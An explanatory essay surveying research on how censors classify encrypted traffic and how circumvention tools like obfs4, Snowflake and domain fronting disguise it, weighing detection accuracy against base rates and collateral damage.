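# What the contest over encrypted-traffic classification shows about adversarial robustness

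## How censors classify encrypted traffic and how circumvention tools disguise it

Encrypted-traffic classification sorts network connections by type (web browsing, a video call, a file transfer) without reading their contents. Internet providers use it to manage their networks, and state censors use it to find and block circumvention tools, the programs people use to reach websites and services that their government has blocked. Since about 2011, in China, Iran, Russia and elsewhere, the makers of these tools have kept changing how their traffic looks, and censors have kept adjusting their classifiers. More than 60 countries control access to information, according to *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (Wails, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024).

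The censor is whoever runs the classifier and blocks the traffic it flags, usually a state working through internet providers that it owns or can command. The evader is the circumvention tool and its users.

### The path from user to proxy

Data travels in packets, small blocks that each carry a sender's address, a destination address and a piece of the content. All the packets of one connection between two machines make up a flow. Censors first blocked traffic by address, drawing up lists of forbidden sites that providers refused to connect to. Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton (2016), in *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship*, describe the standard way around this. The user connects to a proxy, a cooperating server outside the censored network whose address is not on the list, and the proxy relays traffic to and from the forbidden site. Tor, a popular anonymity network,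 passes each connection through three volunteer-run proxies in a row. It also keeps unlisted entry servers, called bridges, for users in censored countries.

A proxy divides the route between user and website in two. The censor cannot reach the stretch from proxy to website, but it typically controls the infrastructure between user and proxy. *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (Khattak, Simon and Murdoch, 2014) explains that most blocking and most countermeasures therefore concentrate there. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) lists the places from which a censor can watch that stretch. The two most relevant here are the international gateways through which traffic leaves the country and the internet service providers, which a state can easily enumerate and often has legal power over.

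At either place the censor can run deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of passing packets as well as their addresses. This takes a lot of computation, so operators usually analyse a copy of the traffic on separate machines to avoid slowing the network down. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the computation, which is to run a quick, rough check on many flows and then a slower analysis of the few that look suspicious.

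China's blocking of Tor in 2011 followed this two-stage pattern. When someone in China connected to an unlisted bridge, inspection equipment flagged the flow as possible Tor traffic. Machines at random Chinese addresses then contacted the bridge and tried to set up a Tor connection. If they succeeded, the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, blocked the bridge's address and port. Researchers use the term active probing for the second stage, in which the censor connects to a suspected proxy to see how it responds. A server that completes a Tor connection is running Tor, so a successful probe confirms the censor's suspicion. But a censor that probes only suspicious servers must first identify them from their traffic.

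### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption scrambles the content of a flow, so a censor can no longer search it for forbidden words. Each packet's addresses stay readable because routers need them to deliver it. The port numbers, which tell the receiving machine which service the packet is for, also stay readable. Anyone on the path can count the packets, measure their sizes, time the gaps between them and note which side sent each one. Video and text produce different packet sizes. An ordinary visit to a web page consists of a small request and a much larger answer, so a tool that keeps sending small requests to check for new data can stand out even when its traffic is encrypted.

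The start of a connection reveals more. Most websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. A TLS connection starts with a message called the ClientHello, in which the user's program lists the encryption methods it supports and, normally, names the site it is connecting to, since one server address may host many sites. In the usual form of TLS, this message is unencrypted. According to Hall and colleagues, the governments of China, Egypt, Iran and South Korea, among others, widely filter traffic by site name.

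China and Iran both identified Tor without breaking its encryption. China recognised it by the list of encryption methods in its early ClientHello, which differed from the lists other programs sent. Iran looked at certificates, the documents with which a server proves its identity. Tor's servers used certificates that would expire fairly soon, while most commercial sites chose expiry dates many years away.

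The recent standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to encrypt the real ClientHello and place it inside an outer one that contains only innocuous values. An onlooker then learns which service provider the user is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. An unencrypted lookup of the site's name can still reveal the site, and so can the server's address if no other site shares it. A censor may also block the feature entirely. In 2020 China began to block every connection that used the standard's forerunner, including harmless ones.

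### Three kinds of disguise

After censors began identifying programs by their traffic, the Tor developers started building pluggable transports, replaceable modules that change how traffic between the user and the proxy looks to an observer. These modules, and similar disguises in other tools, make traffic look random, make it imitate a common protocol, or tunnel it through a real one.

The transport obfs4 produces a stream of data that, from the first packet on, nobody without the key can tell from random bytes, so a censor has no list of encryption methods or certificate date to read. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, call obfs4 and its relatives Shadowsocks and VMess fully encrypted protocols. They object to developers' common claim that such traffic "looks like nothing", because looking random is itself a trait.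 In random data about four of every eight bits are ones, while the opening message of a TLS connection from Chrome 105, padded with zeros, averages 1.56. Nearly all ordinary protocols, even encrypted ones, begin with some such structure, and since November 2021 the Great Firewall has used crude rules that exploit the difference. Looking random also works only if the censor blocks what it recognises and lets the rest through. In 2020 Iran did the reverse for a time, allowing three protocols on certain ports and cutting off any connection there that it could not identify, a policy that random-looking traffic cannot evade.

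StegoTorus, a research system, took the second route and disguised Tor traffic as HTTP, the protocol used to load web pages. HTTP is so common that censors rarely block it outright. But an imitator reproduces only some of the original's behaviour, and StegoTorus left out most of HTTP. An imitator may, for instance, answer one page request with another, which no real web server would do. Dixon and colleagues report that StegoTorus and SkypeMorph, a similar system that imitated Skype calls, were both prohibitively slow and that neither was in use.

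Tunnelling avoids the imitator's problem by sending the hidden traffic through a genuine implementation of a popular protocol. Snowflake, a transport built into the Tor Browser, uses WebRTC, the technology that web browsers use for video and voice calls. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes how a connection is made. The user's program first contacts a matchmaking server, the broker, by an indirect route, for example through a large web service that the censor would be reluctant to block. The broker pairs the user with a volunteer outside the censored network whose browser acts as a proxy. User and volunteer connect directly over WebRTC, and the volunteer's browser forwards the traffic to a bridge, which passes it into Tor. When the volunteer closes the browser, the user's program finds another volunteer,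 and the user notices only a short delay. In March 2024 Snowflake had about 35,000 users connected at any one time and carried around 29 terabytes a day.

Bocovich and colleagues place Snowflake on the imitation side of a scale that runs from imitation to randomness. By the threefold division, however, it is a tunnel, because its packets come from real WebRTC software. A tunnel must also behave like the popular programs that use the same protocol, and Snowflake's data connections tend to last much longer than comparable flows, a difference that a classifier can learn.

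### Counting a censor's mistakes

A censor's classifier can miss a circumvention flow or flag an ordinary one. If the censor blocks whatever the classifier flags, the second kind of error cuts off people who were doing nothing the censor objected to. The harm from this mistaken blocking is called collateral damage.

Two rates measure these errors. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of circumvention flows that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary flows that it flags by mistake. Neither depends on how common circumvention is, because each concerns only one kind of flow. The censor also needs to know how far to trust a flag, and that is a different quantity: precision, the share of flagged flows that really are circumvention. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common circumvention flows are in the traffic.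 Wails and colleagues express the base rate as λ, the number of ordinary flows for each circumvention flow, and give the formula

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR × λ)

When there are λ ordinary flows for every circumvention flow, the classifier flags, on average, TPR circumvention flows for every FPR × λ ordinary flows it flags. Its precision is therefore TPR / (TPR + FPR × λ).

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on λ, the ratio of ordinary flows to circumvention flows. A hypothetical classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. At λ = 1, with 1,000 flows of each kind, it flags 990 circumvention flows and 10 ordinary ones, so its precision is 99%. At λ = 1,000, with 1,000 circumvention flows among a million ordinary ones, it still flags 990 circumvention flows but also flags 10,000 ordinary ones, so its precision falls to 990 / 10,990, or about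 9%. It labels 99% of all flows correctly in both cases.

Even if the classifier caught every circumvention flow, its precision at λ = 1,000 would still be about 9%. Only a lower false-positive rate could raise precision substantially. The rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for half the flags to be right, and to one in 100,000 to match the 99% precision of the balanced test. Wails and colleagues chose 1,000 as an illustration and expect circumvention to be rarer than that on real networks. On a university network, they saw the precision of one published method drop from 97% at a balanced base rate to 3% at λ = 1,000.

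The formula treats each flow separately, but a censor can use host-based detection, counting suspicious flows to each server and acting only after many have accumulated. This changes the calculation considerably. Also, no formula determines how low a precision is too low. In the model of a censor that Wendzel and colleagues describe, the decision combines a classifier's output with an estimate of the collateral damage, and the weight given to that estimate is a political matter that varies between countries and over time.

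### Who attacks and who defends

In machine learning, adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately shapes the inputs to make it fail. Ordinary tests do not measure this because their examples are fixed, while an adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to what the classifier catches. The party that runs the classifier is usually called the defender, and the party that shapes the inputs is called the attacker.

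In the contest over circumvention the censor is therefore the defender and the evader the attacker. These terms describe positions relative to a classifier and carry no moral judgement, though the "attacker" is often someone trying to read blocked news and the "defender" a government trying to stop them. Circumvention researchers use the terms the other way round; Dixon and colleagues, for example, call the censor the adversary. The two sides still act as attackers and defenders usually do. A user whose connection fails has learned something about the classifier, and developers can alter the tool and try again. The censor can also learn from the tool, and Bocovich and colleagues assume in their design that it will download Snowflake, pose as a user and study the connections.

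Wails and colleagues began with a decision tree, a classifier built from a series of simple tests, that looked for obfs4 by the randomness and sizes of its packets. It had 98% recall but far too many false positives. They then tuned it by hand to match obfs4's exact profile. The tuned version kept its precision at base rates roughly a thousand times lower, but its recall fell to 47%. Next they took the evader's side and altered obfs4 so that each bridge could have its own degree of randomness and mix of packet sizes. The tuned classifier had 0% recall against the altered protocol. The altered protocol was also no easier for the first decision tree to detect than the original obfs4.

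A censor could have responded, since a neural network that the researchers trained on the altered protocol detected all of it, with some false positives. One team acted as both censor and evader and stopped after a round or two, so the exercise illustrates brittleness but is poor evidence about who wins in the long run.

People have drawn two opposing conclusions from the contest between censors and circumvention tools. One is that a determined censor can always detect disguised traffic, because no disguise reproduces every trait of the traffic it hides among. The other is that an imperfect disguise is enough to protect the evader, because circumvention is so rare and mistakenly blocking ordinary traffic is so damaging.

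## The case that disguised traffic can always be detected

A censor can always detect disguised traffic, the argument goes, because a disguise must match the traffic it imitates in every respect, and a single difference is enough to reveal it. The censor can also download most circumvention tools and take as long as it needs to compare their traffic with genuine traffic and find a difference. An evader who fixes that flaw still has many others that the censor could find.

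### Why imitations fail

The best-known version of this argument is *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013). They examined SkypeMorph, StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer, a system that imitated internet phone calls, and called all three parrots. They wrote that the censor "needs only to find a few discrepancies", while the parrot must meet a daunting list of requirements.

Their list has twelve requirements. An imitation must reproduce all of the original's side channels and the ways they react to one another. It must respond to malformed messages and lost packets as the original would. Its users must behave typically, since a normal person does not make hundreds of Skype calls at once. It must copy a specific version of a specific program, bugs included, because a web server that handles some errors as Microsoft's software does and others as Apache does matches no real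 server. That version must also be one that people use locally. Skype users in mainland China ran a special local version at the time, so a flawless copy of the international one would have stood out there.

Their clearest example also came from Skype. A genuine call consisted of a main stream, which carried the sound and picture, and a control connection with less traffic. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus were built to evade a censor with powerful statistical tools, so they carefully matched the packet sizes of the main stream. But they left out the control connection, and anyone in charge of a Wi-Fi router could have noticed that it was missing.

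Adding a fake control connection and sending meaningless data over it would still leave the disguise detectable. Houmansadr and colleagues considered this repair and tested how real Skype behaves. When they dropped a few packets from the main stream of a genuine call, activity on the control connection jumped at once, probably because the two ends were renegotiating the quality of the call. A fake connection would not react. To fix that, the designers would have to reproduce Skype's reaction to every kind of network trouble, which would mean nearly rebuilding Skype.

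The paper called imitation "fundamentally flawed" and recommended tunnelling through the real application instead. Some developers agreed. George Kadianakis, a Tor developer, wrote on a Tor mailing list that June that the paper had deepened existing doubts about emulating a popular program without running it. Kadianakis had begun to think about transports built from a real browser and web server.

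### What a difference is worth

The argument proves that a difference exists. Whether a censor can use it depends on how often ordinary traffic shows the same trait, and here the precision formula helps. Precision is exactly one half when TPR = FPR × λ, which means when

λ = TPR / FPR

This value of λ is the test's break-even point. If circumvention is rarer than that, most of the censor's flags are mistakes. Any difference between two kinds of traffic, however small, allows a test with a break-even point above 1, because some trait must be more common in one kind than the other. But at λ = 1,000, most flags are wrong unless the break-even point is above 1,000, and the asymmetry argument does not guarantee that. Houmansadr and colleagues had not measured false positives, so the break-even points of their tests were unknown.

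Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, supplied the missing measurements. They took about 14 million flows captured on the University of Wisconsin's campus networks in 2010, 2013 and 2014 and treated them all as ordinary, so any flow flagged as disguised counted as a mistake. To measure recall, they visited 5,000 popular websites through each of five Tor transports, including obfs4 and two versions of meek, which tunnels traffic through genuine encrypted web connections to Google or Amazon.

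They began with the kind of test that Houmansadr and colleagues had proposed, which looks for violations of a protocol's or file format's rules. StegoTorus hid data in PDF files that lacked the index table giving the location of each part of the document, but 43% of the ordinary PDFs on the campus networks failed the same check. Some were encrypted or badly made, and others were fragments, because browsers often request a long document in pieces.

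A different rule-based test did much better. The researchers sent unusual requests to 9,320 popular websites, and only three answered the same way as a StegoTorus server. But 845 of the sites shared a single pattern of answers. If StegoTorus adopted that pattern, a censor using this test would also flag about 9% of popular sites. A detector that relies on a single difference therefore needs one that ordinary traffic seldom shows, and ordinary traffic breaks many rules.

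Rules don't help against obfs4, which imitates nothing. Wang and colleagues instead measured how random the opening message looked and added a simple length check. The test flagged every obfs4 flow and about 0.26% of the campus flows, for a break-even point of roughly 390. In their words, having "no fingerprint" is itself a fingerprint, and the Great Firewall's 2021 rules exploited the same weakness. The false positives had understandable causes. For example, the test flagged every flow from one video-streaming protocol because it opens with a long random string.

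The tunnel meek passes this test because its connections open like any other secure web connection. To detect it, the researchers used decision trees based on the randomness, sizes and timing of a flow's early packets. The trees averaged 98.6% recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate across the five transports on laboratory traffic. A later set of trees, trained on traffic from several laboratory set-ups, reached 97.0% recall at a 0.19% false-positive rate for obfs4 alone. The false-positive rate for obfs4 was 0.29% on the campus traffic, so its break-even point was about 330.

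The tree for the Google version of meek made 842 mistakes in 14 million flows, which puts its break-even point near 16,000. Meek uses a real protocol, as advised, yet the trees detected both versions of it more easily than the other three transports. Its encryption is genuine, but it keeps checking for new data, and early in a meek flow fewer packets carry content than in most ordinary secure connections.

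These results depended heavily on where the training data came from. A tree trained on a Linux machine on the campus network recognised 99% of the circumvention traffic from that setting, but only 52% of the traffic from a Windows machine on a home network. Wang and colleagues inferred that a censor would need examples from every environment it meant to police. They concluded that a determined censor could reliably detect all five transports, but that simple updates to the transports would defeat almost all of their tests. The advantage would go to whichever side could adapt to the other. This supports a weaker claim than "always", namely that a censor can detect any disguise it has studied until the disguise changes.

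### Testing inside an internet provider

Campus recordings are a limited substitute for traffic on a national network. In *OpenVPN Is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2022), Diwen Xue of the University of Michigan and colleagues moved the work to a live network, Merit, a regional American internet provider with about a million users. They targeted OpenVPN, the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere.

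OpenVPN is detectable because its designers wanted security and speed and had no reason to hide it. Each packet starts with a code for its message type. The client and server also acknowledge each other's set-up messages with small packets of uniform size, which are common at the start of a session and then disappear. The researchers built a filter that looked for these traits in a copy of the internet provider's traffic, then made test connections to the suspected servers. They also connected through 81 VPN configurations themselves, so they knew the correct classification for those flows.

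The system identified 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN flows, or 86%. It also identified 34 of the 41 configurations that providers sold as "obfuscated", some with the promise that even the user's internet provider could not detect them. In about a week of real users' traffic, it flagged 3,638 of more than 10 million flows. The researchers found supporting evidence for all but 393 of these, so they put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.0039%. The break-even point is therefore about 22,000. But for most of the flagged flows the evidence was circumstantial, such as who owned the server's address, so the false-positive rate is only as reliable as that evidence.

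The study is better evidence about the VPN industry than about disguise in general. Four of the five most popular providers used scrambling almost identical to a simple public patch. For 34 of the 41 obfuscated services, the researchers found a plain OpenVPN server at the same address or a neighbouring one. Some services that used obfs4 or another tool with random padding got past the filter.

### A handshake inside a tunnel

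Each sign described so far belongs to a particular tool, whose developers could in principle remove it. The claim that detection is always possible would be much stronger if some sign came from proxying itself. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a sign, the TLS handshakes encapsulated in proxy traffic.

When someone opens a website through a proxy, the browser still sets up its own TLS connection with the site, and the handshake in which they agree on keys travels inside the proxy's encrypted channel. Ending the encryption at the proxy would remove this inner handshake, but it would also let the proxy's operator read everything. The handshake follows a recognisable pattern in which a short message goes out, a much longer reply comes back with the site's certificate, and another short message goes out.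 Encrypting these messages a second time hides their contents but leaves the sizes, directions and order of the packets largely intact. A direct connection rarely contains a second handshake, since the first one already protects the traffic all the way to the site.

The researchers could therefore build their classifier without any proxy traffic. They modelled the handshakes in 26.5 million ordinary TLS flows at Merit, then looked for the same pattern inside encrypted channels. This spared them from collecting examples of every tool in every setting, a burden Wang and colleagues had identified. For 30 days in 2023 they ran the classifier on more than 110 million of the provider's flows, while sending their own traffic through 23 proxy configurations.

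The method developed by Xue and colleagues had a recall of 74% to 85% on the four most widely used protocols. Its false-positive rate was 0.0544% on TLS traffic, which made up nine-tenths of the total. For a typical proxy that hides inside TLS, these rates mean that false alarms outnumber detections once there are more than about 1,400 ordinary flows for each proxied one. Xue and colleagues expected the method to flag more legitimate connections than proxied ones at the scale of a national firewall, and they warned against calling any of the tools "broken". But missed flows matter little to a censor that blocks servers, because a user's browsing creates hundreds of flows and the censor has to catch only one.

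Developers usually respond to this kind of analysis with padding, which adds dummy bytes to packets to hide their sizes. In one configuration of VMess, padding of up to 63 bytes per packet only lowered recall from 86% to 69%. The heavier padding of obfs4 forced the researchers to ignore packet sizes and build a separate classifier based on the order and direction of packets. This classifier still caught 44% of obfs4 flows. Its false-positive rate was 0.61% among flows that standard software could not assign to any known protocol. Those flows made up less than 1% of the traffic, so false positives were only 0.0038% of all flows. Because obfs4 resembles no known protocol, a censor can limit its search to this small group.

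Multiplexing worked better. It merges several streams, such as a page's text and images, into one connection, so packets from one stream fall between those of another's handshake. Recall for VMess dropped from 77% to 23% with two streams per connection and to 17% with eight. The protection disappears when only one stream is active, because nothing interrupts the handshake.

Xue and colleagues argue that neither padding nor multiplexing can solve the problem even in principle. Padding can only make packets larger, and multiplexing can add exchanges between the two sides but not remove them. A nested handshake already produces larger bursts and more exchanges than the start of a normal web visit, so both methods increase the difference. By their calculation, a censor using these two traits alone could rule out 82.5% of legitimate TLS connections while missing 1.5% of the proxied ones. The other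 17.5% of legitimate connections would remain under suspicion, so this could only be a preliminary filter.

The sign is probably weaker now than these figures suggest. The researchers restricted their browser to the older TLS 1.2. When they let the browser and website choose the version, only 38% of flows used TLS 1.2. The TLS 1.3 handshake is shorter and easier to confuse with other exchanges, and the classifier for it produced many more false positives. As websites adopt TLS 1.3, a censor will have fewer of the distinctive TLS 1.2 handshakes to look for.

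### Distance and delay

A proxy also leaves a trace in packet timing. On most internet connections, a computer that receives data sends back a short acknowledgement. On a direct connection, the website sends both the acknowledgement and the answer, so they arrive close together. With a proxy in the middle, the proxy acknowledges the request, but the answer has to come from the website beyond it. If the proxy is in New York and the website in Detroit, this widens the gap between acknowledgement and answer by at least about 15 milliseconds.

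Xue, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*, tested whether an observer could detect this lag. They placed users in five cities, from Hong Kong to Detroit, and proxies in three others, and visited 5,000 popular sites through ten proxy protocols. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, they detected only about 20% of flows. Many popular sites keep copies of their content close to users all over the world, and so also close to the proxy, which shrinks the lag. But a single visit opens dozens of flows, and in more than 70% of visits they detected at least one.

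The break-even point on single flows is very low, at about 20. Repeated chances to classify a server's traffic make a censor more likely to catch a proxy, but also more likely to flag an innocent server. One type of email connection made up less than 1% of traffic but caused nearly a third of the mistakes, and exempting it cut the rate of mistakes by about a third. The paper suggests that a censor is more likely to combine the timing sign with others than to use it alone.

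obfs4 delays packets at random to blur their timing, but in the experiment these delays made detection easier because they lengthened the lag that the test measures. As with padding, the disguise could only increase a quantity that was already too large. The test detected nothing when the researchers sent outgoing and incoming traffic over separate connections, because no single flow then contained both a request and its answer. They left open whether a censor could match up the two connections.

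VPNs have a similar weakness. Hanlon, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting VPN Traffic through Encapsulated TCP Behavior*, looked for the opening exchange and acknowledgements of ordinary internet connections inside VPN tunnels. At a false-positive rate of 0.11%, they found over 99% of the tunnels carrying remote logins but only 32% of those carrying web browsing, in which many connections overlap. They conceded that a censor using the method could block more legitimate traffic than VPN traffic if VPN traffic is rare enough. At these rates, that would happen for browsing, the main use of VPNs in censored countries, when legitimate connections outnumber VPN tunnels by more than about 300 to one.

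### A different disguise for every proxy

Padding, delays and multiplexing all alter the user's traffic. The handshake study and the timing study both concluded that a disguise should instead follow a schedule independent of that traffic, sending dummy packets when there is no data to send and holding data back when the schedule calls for silence. That raises the question of what the schedule should imitate.

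In *CenShaper*, Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi (2026) studied about 12 million TLS connections at a regional American provider and found that nearly every server's traffic differs from the overall average, so there is no single "ordinary" pattern to match. They therefore built a system in which each proxy copies the traffic pattern of a different real server. The test for nested handshakes detected about 3% of the reshaped flows at a 1% false-positive rate, down from over 85%.

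A classifier trained on examples of every disguise in use detected 77% of the proxy traffic at the same false-positive rate, and even that gave it a break-even point of only 77. When trained only on proxies copying other servers, it detected 8.2%. A censor that knows a disguise well can still tell it from the original, as Houmansadr and colleagues would have predicted, but what it learns from one proxy is of little use against the next. Hussain and colleagues shaped only the first 20 data packets after the handshake and did not consider probing, so a censor might find signs of a proxy elsewhere.

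## The case that rarity and collateral damage protect the evader

A censor that has spotted a disguised flow still has to decide whether to block it. People who think the evader has the advantage argue that a circumvention tool can succeed without fooling the censor, as long as blocking it would do the censor more harm than good.

### From rarity to safety

Circumvention is so rare that most of what a censor flags is likely to be ordinary traffic. These mistakes protect the evader only if they also hurt the censor. David Fifield, who developed several circumvention tools for Tor, explains why they do in his doctoral thesis, *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (2017). A state could end circumvention at once by cutting its country off from the internet, but it benefits from the connection, so it has to sort traffic instead, and sorting produces mistakes. Only harm that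 the censor itself feels will deter it. Blocking a hundred extra websites may do it no harm if nobody in the country reads them, but serious harm if officials need one of them for their work. Fifield's example is GitHub, where programmers store and share code. GitHub hosts circumvention software, yet when Fifield wrote, China had never blocked it for more than a few days. The usual explanation is that Chinese programmers cannot work without it.

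Finally, the tool shares its appearance or its servers with traffic that the state needs. The resemblance can be imperfect, as long as trying to tell the two apart produces more mistakes than the censor will accept. But even a perfect copy gives no protection if the censor is willing to block the protocol it copies. This is a weakness of obfs4, which resembles only the small share of traffic that standard software cannot identify.

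An inequality shows how these steps combine. Suppose the censor gains B from blocking one circumvention flow and loses C from blocking one ordinary flow. Acting on a test pays only when the average gain per circumvention flow on the network, TPR × B, is greater than the average loss, FPR × λ × C, which means when

λ < (TPR / FPR) × (B / C)

Here TPR / FPR is the test's break-even point, and B / C is the value the censor puts on stopping one circumvention flow, measured in ordinary flows. The randomness test that Wang and colleagues ran on obfs4 had a break-even point of about 390, so at λ = 1,000 it would block about 2.6 ordinary flows for every obfs4 flow it blocked. That would be worthwhile for a censor willing to lose three ordinary flows to stop one obfs4 flow, but not for one that values the two equally. If C is zero, blocking is worthwhile however rare circumvention is, so rarity protects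 the evader only when the censor cares about blocking ordinary flows by mistake.

### What censors did in the field

In *SoK: Towards Grounding Censorship Circumvention in Empiricism*, Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2016) compared the attacks real censors used with those considered in 55 documents about circumvention tools, many of them academic papers. To find the real attacks, they read 31 measurement studies of censorship and searched 747 Tor blog posts and 13,337 reports in Tor's bug tracker, dating from December 2007 to March 2015, for incidents of blocking.

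Real censors acted early in a connection, or before it began. They blocked Tor's website, collected the addresses of its entry servers by posing as users, or looked for telltale details in a connection's first messages. Many of the papers studied later features, such as packet sizes and timing over a whole session, which a censor can analyse only by storing data about every flow. Real censors also watched traffic passively or sent their own test connections. Tschantz and colleagues found none that altered a user's traffic in transit to see how the two ends would react, although five of the 37 attacks in the papers worked that way.

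The clearest sign that censors care about collateral damage is how their tests behave when their equipment misses a packet, either because it cannot keep up or because the traffic takes another route. If a censor looks for something only Tor sends, such as its unusual list of encryption methods, missing that packet lets a Tor user through, whereas a censor that blocks traffic because something is absent will block an innocent person. The test that exposed SkypeMorph by its missing control connection is of the second kind, because a genuine Skype call would look fake whenever the equipment missed its control packets. Many tests in the papers had this flaw. The tests censors actually used erred towards letting circumvention through, wherever Tschantz and colleagues could tell.

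This pattern has other explanations. Checking for Tor's list of encryption methods is cheap as well as precise, so a censor that cared only about its equipment budget might have chosen it too. Few people used the disguises that called for elaborate attacks, so censors had little reason to attempt them. And when Tschantz and colleagues could imagine both a cautious and a careless way for a censor to exploit a weakness, they assumed the cautious one, which builds part of the conclusion into the data.

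Their finding that internet shutdowns were rare and brief is harder to explain away. Egypt and Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2012 switched off the internet entirely, but only for days or weeks. A shutdown stops every evader without needing a classifier, so a censor that didn't mind collateral damage would have little reason to end it.

Tschantz and colleagues also recorded how China responded when a tool stopped being rare. VPN Gate, a network of volunteer-run VPN servers, attracted more than 5,000 users from China soon after its launch in March 2013. Three days after the launch, China blocked its website and its central list of servers. Fifield observes more generally that almost any tool, even a badly flawed one, works while only a few people use it. A rare tool is therefore safe partly because the censor ignores it, and it loses that protection when it becomes popular.

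### Collateral freedom

A tool with many users needs to be hard to block without also blocking traffic that the censor values. For *Collateral Freedom* (2013), Robinson, Yu and An surveyed 1,175 people in China who were getting around the national firewall and found that most relied on such tools. The most popular was GoAgent, which ran on Google's cloud platform and used the same network addresses as Gmail and Google's business services. Next came VPNs, which the Chinese offices of foreign companies also needed. Tor had no such commercial use, so China could block it without penalty, and it had lost about 85% of its users there. Robinson and colleagues concluded that people were relying on tools that the government could block but "does not want the Firewall to block".

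The survey is a poor guide to Chinese users in general. It spread from acquaintance to acquaintance, and the contacts of two people supplied 906 of the responses. Nearly 90% of the respondents were men, and almost two-thirds were students or worked in information technology. GoAgent, which someone first had to upload to Google's servers, would suit such a group better than it would suit most people. But the sample's bias towards technical users doesn't explain why so many had given up tools built specifically to defeat censorship. Three times as many respondents had ever used Freegate, one of those tools, as had used it in the past month.

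### How domain fronting worked

GoAgent used an early form of domain fronting. Fifield, Lan and colleagues (2015) developed the technique for the circumvention systems Tor, Lantern and Psiphon in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*. Large web companies run many sites behind shared entry servers. A request normally names the site in the address lookup and the ClientHello, which an onlooker can read, and again inside the encrypted part. In a fronted request, the readable name belongs to a popular site and the encrypted name to a proxy that is another customer of the same company. The entry server decrypts the request and forwards it to the proxy named inside, while the censor sees only a visit to the popular site.

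The method does not depend on secrecy. Even a censor that knows the tool, the proxy and the popular site used as cover must either allow the tool or block the site for everyone. Fifield therefore advises designers to ask what a censor would lose by blocking a tool, rather than whether it can.

The traffic did not have to match ordinary browsing exactly either. In one comparison, 60% of connections through meek, Tor's fronting transport, lasted at least five minutes, compared with 13% of a research laboratory's ordinary connections to Google. A test based on that difference would have a break-even point below 5, though the meek sample contained only ten connections. Wang and colleagues soon found far better ways to tell the two apart. Yet in 2015 Fifield and colleagues knew of no country that had used packet sizes or similar statistics to block anything.

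People took up domain fronting quickly. Meek became easy to select in the Tor Browser in October 2014, and by May 2015 it had nearly 4,000 simultaneous users. The developers had to pay the web companies for the traffic, and the bills totaled more than $52,000 by early 2017.

The first serious test came in June 2014, when China blocked every Google service, fourteen months after Robinson and colleagues had described Google's platform as too disruptive to block. GoAgent stopped working properly, but Fifield and colleagues could not tell whether it was the reason for the block. They noted that China could block Twitter and Facebook partly because it had domestic replacements, which not every censor has. Fronting through other companies continued to work in China.

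### The cloud companies withdraw

Other governments were unwilling to accept that collateral damage. After Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates blocked the messaging app Signal, it began fronting through Google. None of the four blocked google.com for a year and a half, and Signal kept working.

Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, described how this ended in *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), where he wrote that the censors "didn't have to do anything but wait". Google had been refusing fronted requests from Iran because of how it interpreted American sanctions law, and in early 2018 campaigners pressed it to change its mind. The pressure instead drew the attention of Google's leaders to domain fronting, and they began to debate whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that entire countries wished to block. A month later Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it was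 ending the practice. Signal prepared to front through Souq.com, a site owned by Amazon, but Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account and announced changes that would stop fronting across its delivery network.

Some reporters suspected pressure from Russia, which that April was blocking millions of Google and Amazon addresses to try to stop Telegram, another messaging app. Marlinspike does not mention such pressure in his account. Cloudflare, another large network, had acted against fronting in 2015, after a newspaper article about the technique. Microsoft did the same in January 2024, according to Sam Bent's *Domain Fronting*.

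The four governments had behaved as the argument from collateral damage predicts, and Signal still lost its protection. The argument accounts for the harm that blocking a popular site does to the censor, but not for the harm to the site's owner. A blocked company loses business in that country, and it gains little from fronting beyond the fees for traffic. Fifield and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a censor could threaten a company with such a block. The threat can succeed even if the censor would rather not carry it out, as long as the company fears the loss more.

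Later designs have not entirely escaped this dependence. Snowflake's users may still need a large web service to reach its matchmaking server. Refraction networking avoids unwilling helpers by asking network operators to install special routers, which recognise a hidden mark in a user's traffic to a permitted site and divert it to a forbidden one. To block this method, a censor would have to send traffic around those routers, which is expensive. However, the method works only where operators agree to take part. Fifield reports a successful test in 2017.

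### How a censor can lower the price

Those who think detection wins can accept the inequality and reply that the censor controls some of its terms. For example, the censor can narrow its target. A Chinese law of late 2012 required VPN providers to record their customers' real names. Robinson and colleagues expected this to help the authorities separate business users from everyone else, and perhaps eventually to block all but approved VPNs. Foreign companies' need for VPNs would then no longer protect private users. Active probing also narrows the target, because it can clear innocent servers that the classifier flagged.

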